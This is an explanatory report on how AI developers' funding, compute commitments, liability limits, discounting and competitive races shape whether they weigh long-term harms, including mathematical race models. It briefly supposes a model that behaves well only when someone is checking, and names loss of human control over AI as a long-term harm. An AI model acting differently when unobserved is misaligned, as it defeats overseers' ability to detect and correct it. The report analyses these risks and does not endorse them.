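# Financial Incentives and AGI Hype: How Large Investment Shapes Whether AI Developers Weigh Long-Term Consequences

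## How is advanced AI paid for, and how could the money affect judgment?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A small number of developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build it. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Developers need more compute (chips, data centers and electricity) than most businesses could buy with revenue from their own sales. So they raise money from outsiders or rely on a rich parent company, and much of what they offer in return is a share in whatever AGI turns out to be worth. The people who make that offer also decide how long to test a model, when to release it and how seriously to take the chance that it does harm, so the need to raise money could bias those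 decisions.

### Terms

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. For several years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, which gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined.

Hype means claims about a technology's future that go beyond the evidence available at the time and help to attract money, staff or attention. A hyped claim can still come true. Commercial pressure is the push to act sooner or more cheaply that comes from investors, customers, debts and rivals. Even a manager who likes her investors and believes in her product can feel it every quarter.

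The consequences of AI appear over different timescales. Short-term consequences appear within a product's first year or so, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's records. Medium-term consequences take several years, as when firms gradually stop hiring beginners for work that software now does. Long-term consequences last for decades or cannot be reversed, and the standard example is a loss of human control over AI systems. A developer hears about deleted records from a customer within days, but a loss of control might not affect sales in any year until it was too late to undo.

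A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic has this legal form, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The requirement to "balance" these interests is vague, which is one reason Anthropic has added special voting rules. Still, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would discount the shares because of the public benefit status. They would have reason to do so only if they thought the directors' duty might someday reduce their returns.

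### From investors to data centers

The first money usually comes from venture funds, which buy stakes in young private companies. They expect most of those stakes to disappoint and rely on a few enormous successes to make up for the rest, so they favor founders who can describe an enormous success. AI companies soon raised more than venture funds ordinarily provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total Anthropic had raised before its listing at $141 billion, and a good part of that came from companies that also sell it compute.

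The cloud companies Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. Zinner (2026) traced the payments in both directions in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, a newsletter analysis of the prospectus. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares in April and holds another $6.2 billion in older interest-free loans. When those loans fall due, Amazon may deduct repayment from what it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Similarly, close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

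The money is still real, since Anthropic gets chips and its customers pay their bills. But a supplier that is also a shareholder depends on the developer's growth for both its sales and the value of its shares, so it is poorly placed to be the skeptical outsider who asks whether that growth should wait.

Lenders also supply some of the money. Anthropic has a credit line and has issued convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. Broadcom leases it equipment and, Zinner found, also provides a financing line specifically for the rent. Public shareholders came last. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic completed an $81.3 billion initial public offering, the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

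Developers spend most of the money on compute. According to Zinner, Anthropic's computing costs were roughly double its sales in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its much larger sales in the first half of 2026. Developers use some of that capacity to answer customers' requests and some to train the next model. Staff are also expensive, and companies pay them partly in shares. OpenAI's share awards came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The researchers who assess a model's risks therefore often own shares in the company that wants to sell it.

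### Why compute contracts set deadlines

Shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after a company has paid everybody else, but the company does not have to pay them by a set date. If growth disappoints, the share price falls, investors complain, and the board may replace the chief executive. A compute contract, by contrast, sets an amount and a due date, and the supplier can sue if it is not paid.

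Zinner set out the terms of Anthropic's largest agreements:

| Supplier | Spending | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion minimum | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion minimum | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion minimum | May 2033 | Only after such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it never delivered |
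| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The first three rows add up to about $269 billion that Anthropic has to spend whether or not it uses the capacity, subject to some adjustments. The SpaceXAI commitment is less firm, but it will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

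The minimum payments in compute contracts are due whether or not a model ships on time. A rational manager with plenty of cash should therefore ignore them when deciding whether to test for another three months, because the delay loses the same sales with or without the contract. But the contracts make a bad year more dangerous. A company that owes money only to its shareholders can survive a shortfall in sales, while one with minimum payments can default and may then lose its chips and its independence. The pressure to rush should be faint when the company has plenty of cash and severe when it is running out. The claim that compute contracts make developers rush therefore depends partly on how close those developers are to default.

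Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn. To narrow the gap, it has been offering lower rates to customers who sign multi-year deals they cannot cancel. Anthropic told investors that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

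Some of the equity funding also depends on growth targets, which can create pressure to meet deadlines much as debt does. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but part of that depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses the target. Anthropic says it has historically beaten the targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones.

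Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described having to order computing capacity years before he knows how much revenue it will bring in. The company loses customers to competitors if he orders too little, and may be unable to pay if he orders too much. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is cautious if the percentiles are right, but there is little history to estimate them from in a business whose sales have multiplied within a year.

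### How much rests on growth

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute purchases, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals, and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Developers therefore have a sound reason to sign long contracts, which lower the price of compute but commit them to future spending.

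Anthropic's November 2 filing put its total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. Eight days later, an amended filing raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments on the rest extend to 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

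At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, a little less than its commitments for the coming year, even before paying salaries. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute near 55 percent of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would then need average sales of roughly $210 billion a year, about three times the current pace.

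Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September. Even at the third quarter's slower growth rate of 47 percent, sales would triple in three more quarters, though the company expects its growth rate to decline. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the coming year's commitments, and its public offering then brought in more. Mowshowitz stressed that the company had used little of its investors' money. It still had $131 billion of the $141 billion, and its operations brought in cash in the first half of the year. In late 2026, Anthropic can make payroll without rushing out a product. Its financial risk lies in later years, when its commitments are larger and meeting them depends on revenue having grown.

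Shareholders are counting on even more than the suppliers are. Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic earned $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the current pace. The offering then valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Shareholders can't sue Anthropic for earning less than PitchBook's estimate, but every employee who holds shares will see the share price.

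OpenAI has less financial room. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Some outlets give the loss as $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion in share awards that the adjusted figure leaves out, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Relative to revenue, the adjusted loss shrank from $1.50 per dollar in the previous quarter to about $1.09. At the end of November, annualized revenue, a recent period's sales stretched over a year, was roughly $50 billion, unchanged from two months before and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this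 year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little under three years at that rate. It was also struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round as AI shares fell, even after it had cut the sum and the valuation it was asking for. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have no audited list of its compute commitments to compare with Anthropic's.

AI developers rely on companies that build data centers. Five of these companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). This consists of $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin, some of them running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a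 year earlier. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's figures, notes that the count includes some consumer hardware and media content but excludes the companies' existing leases and debts.

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Comparing this with the five companies' $3 trillion exaggerates the gap, because those companies have many other customers and use much of the capacity in their own products. Adding Anthropic's $900 billion to the $3 trillion could count some of the same money twice, because Anthropic promises money to Google, which promises money to builders and power companies. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies ever, into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. If developers' growth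 fell short, their suppliers would bring in less money than planned while still having large fixed bills to pay.

### Three ways the money could matter

These figures show that a great deal of money depends on rapid growth, but not that anyone judges risk badly because of it. Suppose a developer has a new model ready. On a fair reading of the evidence, releasing it now carries a 3 percent chance of a serious accident, and three more months of testing would cut that chance to 1 percent. The executive in charge releases it now. Money could have led to that decision in quite different ways.

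Bad incentives can lead an AI developer to risk an accident even when she estimates the risk correctly. She might privately put the chance at 3 percent, but her company would collect the sales from an early release, strangers would bear most of the damage from an accident, and a rival is about to launch.

Or her stake may have changed her estimate. Before she held shares, she would have estimated 3 percent from the same test results. Now she sincerely estimates 1 percent. She has found good reasons to doubt the alarming test but has not examined the reassuring one as closely. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants by judging the evidence for it less strictly than the evidence against it.

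Money could also affect a company's judgment without changing anyone's mind. Suppose an executive has always thought the risk was 1 percent. Investors funded her company, and the board promoted her, over people who said 3 percent and wanted to go slower. This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins, stays or gets funded.

Strictly speaking, a financial stake distorts a person's judgment only if they would have judged the same evidence differently without it. Only the executive whose estimate slid from 3 to 1 percent meets that definition. The other two would hold their views anyway, though all three release the model on the same day. The difference matters most to someone who wants to change the outcome. Making the company pay for accidents would move the executive who knows the risk is 3 percent. It would have much less effect on one who sincerely believes the risk is 1 percent,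 since she expects few accidents. She needs a second opinion from someone without shares in the company. Where executives were selected for their views, outside reviewers help only if they are not selected in the same way.

Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence that tracks individuals over time, and such evidence is scarce. If incentives change conduct but not beliefs, employees' private estimates of risk, given in anonymous surveys or forecasts that reward accuracy, should match those of informed outsiders. The company's conduct should be out of line with those estimates and should change soon after the incentives do. If financial stakes alter beliefs, a person's estimate should fall after she acquires shares and perhaps drift back after she sells them, even when she answers in private and is rewarded for accuracy. If selection explains the pattern, people who join developers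 should have differed from their peers before they joined, and their estimates should not change afterwards. The average inside the company would then change only when people arrive or leave.

These signs are harder to read in real careers, because a researcher who joins a developer gets shares at about the same time as access to unreleased models and internal test results. If she then worries less, the reason may be what she has learned. This is why the definition requires the same evidence, and why the most useful comparison is with people who see the same material but own no shares, such as outside evaluators with full access or employees who have given up their shares. Selection can also run the other way, since some people join developers because they think the danger is great and want to be present when decisions are made.

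Financial incentives can distort judgment in different directions. A company that markets itself as cautious gives its staff a reason to find its rivals' models alarming. A financial stake can also make someone more careful. An employee whose savings depend on the company may read accident reports that a colleague with only a salary would skip. If she changes her mind because of those reports, she is responding to new evidence, and the change is not a distortion.

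## Why might a profitable decision ignore long-term harm?

Even if a developer has no rivals to rush it, and its executives estimate every risk correctly despite owning shares, it can still profit from releasing a model that does more harm than good on average. This is because a company counts the losses it expects to bear itself, and much of the damage from an AI system could fall on other people or arrive many years later.

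### Costs that fall on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in the decision that causes it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it, but the towns downstream are left with polluted water. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the same market failure in AI. One of its examples is a system that people use to make fake intimate images. The victims never bought the system, and its price doesn't reflect the harm to them.

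Externalities can also be good. If a model helps find a drug, patients benefit even if they never paid the developer, so a company that looks only at its own sales may release too little.

The usual legal remedy for harmful externalities is liability. If a company must pay for the damage it does, the damage becomes a cost like electricity or rent. Economists have shown that under ideal conditions, with rational companies, full information and courts that work, a liable company takes as much care as it should. Liability gives a company less reason to take care when it could not pay for the damage, when payment is so far in the future that it barely affects the decision, or when nobody can prove who should pay.

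### A company can lose only what it has

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that people and companies ignore any damage they might cause beyond what their assets can cover. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court cannot take more from her. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

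Limited liability also protects shareholders. People harmed by a company cannot claim its shareholders' houses or other personal assets, so the shareholders' total loss cannot exceed the value of the company.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A developer worth $1 trillion can gain $12 billion by releasing a model now. The release carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm, about a sixth of what the United States produces in a year. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The developer can lose only its $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It releases the model and comes out $2 billion ahead on average, while society as a whole comes out $38 billion behind. (If customers got another $38 billion of value beyond what they paid, society would break even.)

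The example uses the company's market value, which includes the profits investors expect in later years. Owners lose those profits too if the company fails. Victims could collect far less than $1 trillion, because much of a developer's value lies in its staff and prospects.

The $2 billion is also only an average. The developer has a 99 percent chance of becoming 1.2 percent richer and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. A founder with her whole fortune in the company might well refuse that bet, but an investor with small stakes in fifty companies has less reason to refuse.

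Limited liability distorts decisions only when the possible disaster is very large. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that any company seems able to insure. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, that many startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money. Both have since grown richer, and Anthropic's cash and credit would now cover that sum several times over. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected insolvency to be the industry's main distortion and was surprised to find that it probably was not. The effect is well documented in other industries. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability, and a study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

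A higher valuation gives a developer more to lose. At $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its public offering, the expected loss in the example rises to $15 billion and the release is no longer profitable. By bidding up a developer's shares, investors could therefore make it more careful, though the gain from a release would probably grow too.

Limited liability also weakens a company's incentive to take precautions, because the company can lose no more than its assets. In Shavell's model, society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm from an accident is as small as possible. A company that cares only about averages minimizes the cost of care plus its own expected loss, so it spends too little on care when the potential harm exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets could cause a $5 trillion disaster, and a $7 billion testing program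 would cut the chance of that disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The program would reduce society's expected loss by $25 billion but the developer's by only $5 billion, which is less than the program costs, so the developer skips it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any damage it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts required the testing program, the developer would run it, because spending $7 billion on tests would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. It would then release the model and make a $5 billion profit, although the remaining risk would still cost society $25 billion on average. Shavell noted that a negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, but does not stop it from doing something harmful enough that it should not be done even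 with care. The rule also works only if courts know what adequate testing of an AI model looks like.

Governments sometimes limit liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed that AI developers should pay for certain disasters regardless of fault, but only up to a legal limit, as in the nuclear industry. He answered the concern that a limit might encourage carelessness by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, and that a stated limit would make the risk easier to insure.

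### Harm that arrives in ten years

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker reduces the weight of future gains and losses. A dollar lost in ten years counts as about 39 cents today at a 10 percent rate, and about 82 cents at 2 percent. Companies have a good reason to discount, because money they don't spend today can earn a return. If a developer put 39 cents into a compensation fund that reliably earned 10 percent a year, the fund would hold a dollar when victims needed it ten years later. But a company can discount a future loss without setting aside any money, and returns of 10 percent are seldom reliable.

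Now put the disaster in the example ten years away, while the $12 billion gain still comes at once:

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss if the disaster is immediate | Expected loss if it is ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Society, which bears all $5 trillion and discounts at 2 percent | $50 billion | $41 billion |
| A company that could pay all $5 trillion and discounts at 10 percent | $50 billion | $19.3 billion |
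| A company that can lose only $1 trillion and discounts at 10 percent | $10 billion | $3.9 billion |

The limit on what the company can lose affects the decision more than the discount rate does. The limit divides the expected loss by five, while ten years of discounting at 10 percent instead of 2 percent divides it by a little more than two. The limit alone makes the release profitable, but with the higher discount rate alone, a company that could cover the full loss would still expect to lose $19.3 billion to gain $12 billion.

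Discounting matters more when the disaster is further away or the company is richer. If the disaster were 15 years away, even a company that could pay for it in full would release the model. At about 21 years, the difference in discount rates would shrink the loss as much as the limit on what the company can pay does. A company worth $1.5 trillion would hold the model back if the disaster were immediate, but would release it if the disaster were ten years away, because its expected loss would then be only $5.8 billion.

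The 10 percent rate is an assumption, but companies do often use higher discount rates than their cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require) would justify. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that companies mentioned in conference calls with investors. They found large gaps between those rates and the companies' cost of capital, and when that cost changed, companies took many years to adjust their rates. NBER's summary of the research, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, reports that discount rates move by an average of 0.25 percentage points for each one-point change in the cost of capital. In the same summary, Gormsen and Huber note that the gap is wider for companies that face little competition, though one might expect such companies to be more patient. These figures describe how companies judge investments, and nobody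 has shown that executives apply the same rates to disasters.

Managers may not look as far ahead as their companies do. As Trout notes, they stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing a very rare accident.

### Harm that nobody can trace

The example so far depends on a court knowing whom to blame. If there were only a one in five chance of that, and the company otherwise lost nothing, its expected loss from an immediate disaster would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. This would weaken its incentive as much as limited liability does.

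Blame for harm caused by AI is hard to assign because one company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys the application, and a user types the request. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risks. They think it is unclear whether existing liability law is adequate for such cases, and they expect the growing use of AI agents with less human oversight to add to the uncertainty.

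Some harms have no single victim with a good reason to sue. If a product does $10 of damage to each of 200 million people, the total is $2 billion, but hardly anybody will hire a lawyer over $10. Class actions exist partly to solve this problem, but they still need somebody to notice the damage and prove its cause. A graduate who would have gotten a job if coding agents didn't exist usually cannot know that they harmed her.

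Companies give less weight to a loss that is years away, and the delay also makes the harm harder to trace to its cause. After ten years, the model may be out of use, the records gone and the executives working elsewhere.

### Why safety can pay

A developer that ignored every harm it did not have to pay for would still have strong reasons to make a safe product. The most obvious is that its customers want one. A bank that uses an AI model to process payments will pay more for a model that doesn't make up transactions. Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice, so if a model deletes their files, they can move their work elsewhere within a week, long before a court hears the case.

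Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. When customers can judge a product's safety, they pay less for a dangerous one, which gives companies some of the same incentive to take care that liability law does. The research he reviews finds that stricter liability sometimes does little to improve product safety, and that companies take less care when customers cannot see how safe a product is. An AI developer's customers can count a model's wrong answers, but few can check whether it would help somebody build a weapon.

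Scandals can cost a company sales, but the best evidence suggests that customers and business partners do little to punish harm to outsiders. If they punished polluters, a polluter's market value should fall by more than its fines, damages and cleanup costs. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the loss in value was about equal to those costs, so legal penalties accounted for nearly all of it. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and found the same pattern in newer data. AI companies might fare worse than polluters. A refinery's pollution doesn't make its gasoline any worse for drivers, but a bank may reasonably worry that a model that harmed a stranger will also harm the bank.

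Insurers give companies another reason to be careful, because they charge this year's managers a premium for the risk of a future disaster. In the example, full insurance against an immediate disaster would cost at least $50 billion, so the developer would hold back the model. But the developer has little reason to buy full insurance, because four-fifths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. This is why Shavell expected companies with too few assets to insure too little.

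Even a willing developer could not buy that much cover. Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe) at about $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Where insurers can offer full cover, requiring companies to buy it should stop them from doing things that cause more harm than good, at least under strict liability, because the premium reflects the whole expected harm. Shavell showed that this works even if insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. In that case, though, insured companies may take less care than uninsured ones, because care does not lower their premiums and the insurer will pay for any accident.

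A company that expects to last has reasons to be patient. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company tries to protect its future profits as well as its current assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the company may take even more care than society would want. If weak profits are the more likely cause, it takes too little care, because every dollar it spends on care brings bankruptcy closer. Real companies seem to behave somewhat like this. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. This is another reason to expect more patience from a developer with plenty of cash.

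High expectations could add to that patience. If a developer's owners think it will one day be worth $10 trillion, they would expect an accident that ruins it to cost them far more than their shares are worth today. Belief in AGI can therefore make a company more cautious, although it also makes the next model look more valuable.

Keeping thorough safety records can be in a developer's financial interest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that such records protect the public and reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. It concedes that lawsuits come after the harm and cannot prevent all of it.

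### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many people use AI through a company that buys access to someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such a market, in which several competing companies buy from a single AI provider. Its example is a group of travel agencies that all use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

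The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own purposes, and competes for customers. More safety training data makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the last.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, some of them to travelers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Those travelers add to the agency's sales but not to the industry's. In Tsoy's formulas, when four agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in one agency's costs is worth twice as much to that agency as to the industry.

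The agencies may still spend too little. Tsoy also compares their spending with a broader measure that adds consumers' gains from trade to the industry's profits. With services of that kind, their spending exceeds this higher standard only if there are at least eight agencies. Even this measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Competition also shrinks profits, and each agency's ideal level of safety falls as more agencies join the market.

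The provider may invest too little in safety because it earns money from that work only by charging agencies more for access, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with them. Suppose that $10 million of safety work would save each of ten agencies $1.5 million. The work is worth $15 million to the agencies, but a provider that captures half the gain would collect only $7.5 million, so it would not do the work. The agencies would all be better off if they split the cost, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided how much to spend. The provider does not always invest too little, because a single improvement helps every customer, so the return grows with the number of customers.

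A regulator could make the provider liable for accidents. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass on the cost. Adding new liability would increase spending on safety if extra training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it could reduce spending, since everybody would have less profit to invest.

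All of this is theory, without data from real AI companies. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his result applies to common mistakes that cost the agencies money and become rarer with more training.

### Which harms the market notices

Commercial motives work best on harms that are visible, quick and attributable, especially when the victim is a customer:

| Harm | Who suffers | How soon and how clearly it appears | Commercial reason to prevent it |
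|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's records | The customer | Within days, with a log to prove it | Strong: the customer can leave or sue |
| A travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice | A traveler, then the agency | Within weeks | Fairly strong for the agency, weaker for the model's provider |
| Somebody makes fake intimate images with a model | A stranger | Quickly, but the victim may not know which model it was | Weak without a lawsuit or a scandal |
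| Companies stop hiring beginners | Young workers | Over years, mixed with other causes | Very weak: the developer's customers save on wages |
| People lose control of AI systems | Possibly everybody | Perhaps too late to correct | Weak: the harm could exceed what any company can pay or insure |

The market could still reduce the chance of losing control of AI if the work that makes a model reliable for customers also makes it safe in rarer, more serious situations. A developer that trains a coding agent to stop and ask before deleting files may also get an agent that does the same before more harmful actions. But customers reward the behavior they can see. A developer whose model behaves well only when someone is checking will keep its customers until the bad behavior is discovered.

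## What changes when several companies race for the same prize?

The developer in the examples so far could delay a release by three months and lose only three months of sales. With a rival close behind, it might lose the whole market. A race is a contest in which the first to reach a goal gains much more than the rest. Researchers have been building mathematical models of a race to powerful AI since at least 2013. The models all show that a rival can push a company into risks it would refuse if it were alone. They differ on whether more competitors or more money increase the danger, and whether companies could slow down without a government forcing them to.

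### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability, c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

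A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e mostly measures how much of the prize goes to the winner. A developer that could profit from selling the second-best model has a low e, while one that sold its shares at a price that makes sense only if it comes first has a high e, however its managers feel about their rivals. Fundraising could therefore make a race more dangerous by raising e.

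Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5, and e is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.2, and the follower can beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − e), or 0.24, so the follower chooses the lower safety level and wins.

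The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.5. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth at most 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting. The leader wins the race, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. Undercutting the leader is worth s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the follower gives up once s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader takes the highest level of safety at which that holds:

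winner's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

If a leader's advantage is halved, it can take only half as many precautions without losing its lead, and if two teams are exactly level, the winner takes none.

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. They also varied what the teams know. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

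| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, although the effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough. Knowing more can also increase the danger, which surprised the authors. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows it could lose the race by taking precautions. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each precaution it skips, and with two teams and these numbers that is never worth the risk.

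Sharing the prize should make the race safer by lowering e, so that losing is less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restated the model to test a proposal in which companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Suppose both teams in the example above pledge half of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar it keeps. The paper's formula then lowers e from 0.6 to 0.375, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

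Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by joining such a clause, especially when the race is most dangerous, provided that everybody joins. But a company that has built the most powerful technology in the world may be hard to hold to its promise. Another difficulty has grown since 2021. The original proposal treated enormous profits as so unlikely that companies would give up little by pledging them. Anthropic's shareholders have now paid a price based on the expectation of enormous profits, so the same pledge would take away part of what they bought.

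### More companies, or more money for each

Teams in the 2013 model have a fixed capability and no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each company a budget to divide between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. One intuitive reason is that a company's safety spending helps only if that company wins, which happens half the time with two equal companies and one time in ten with ten.

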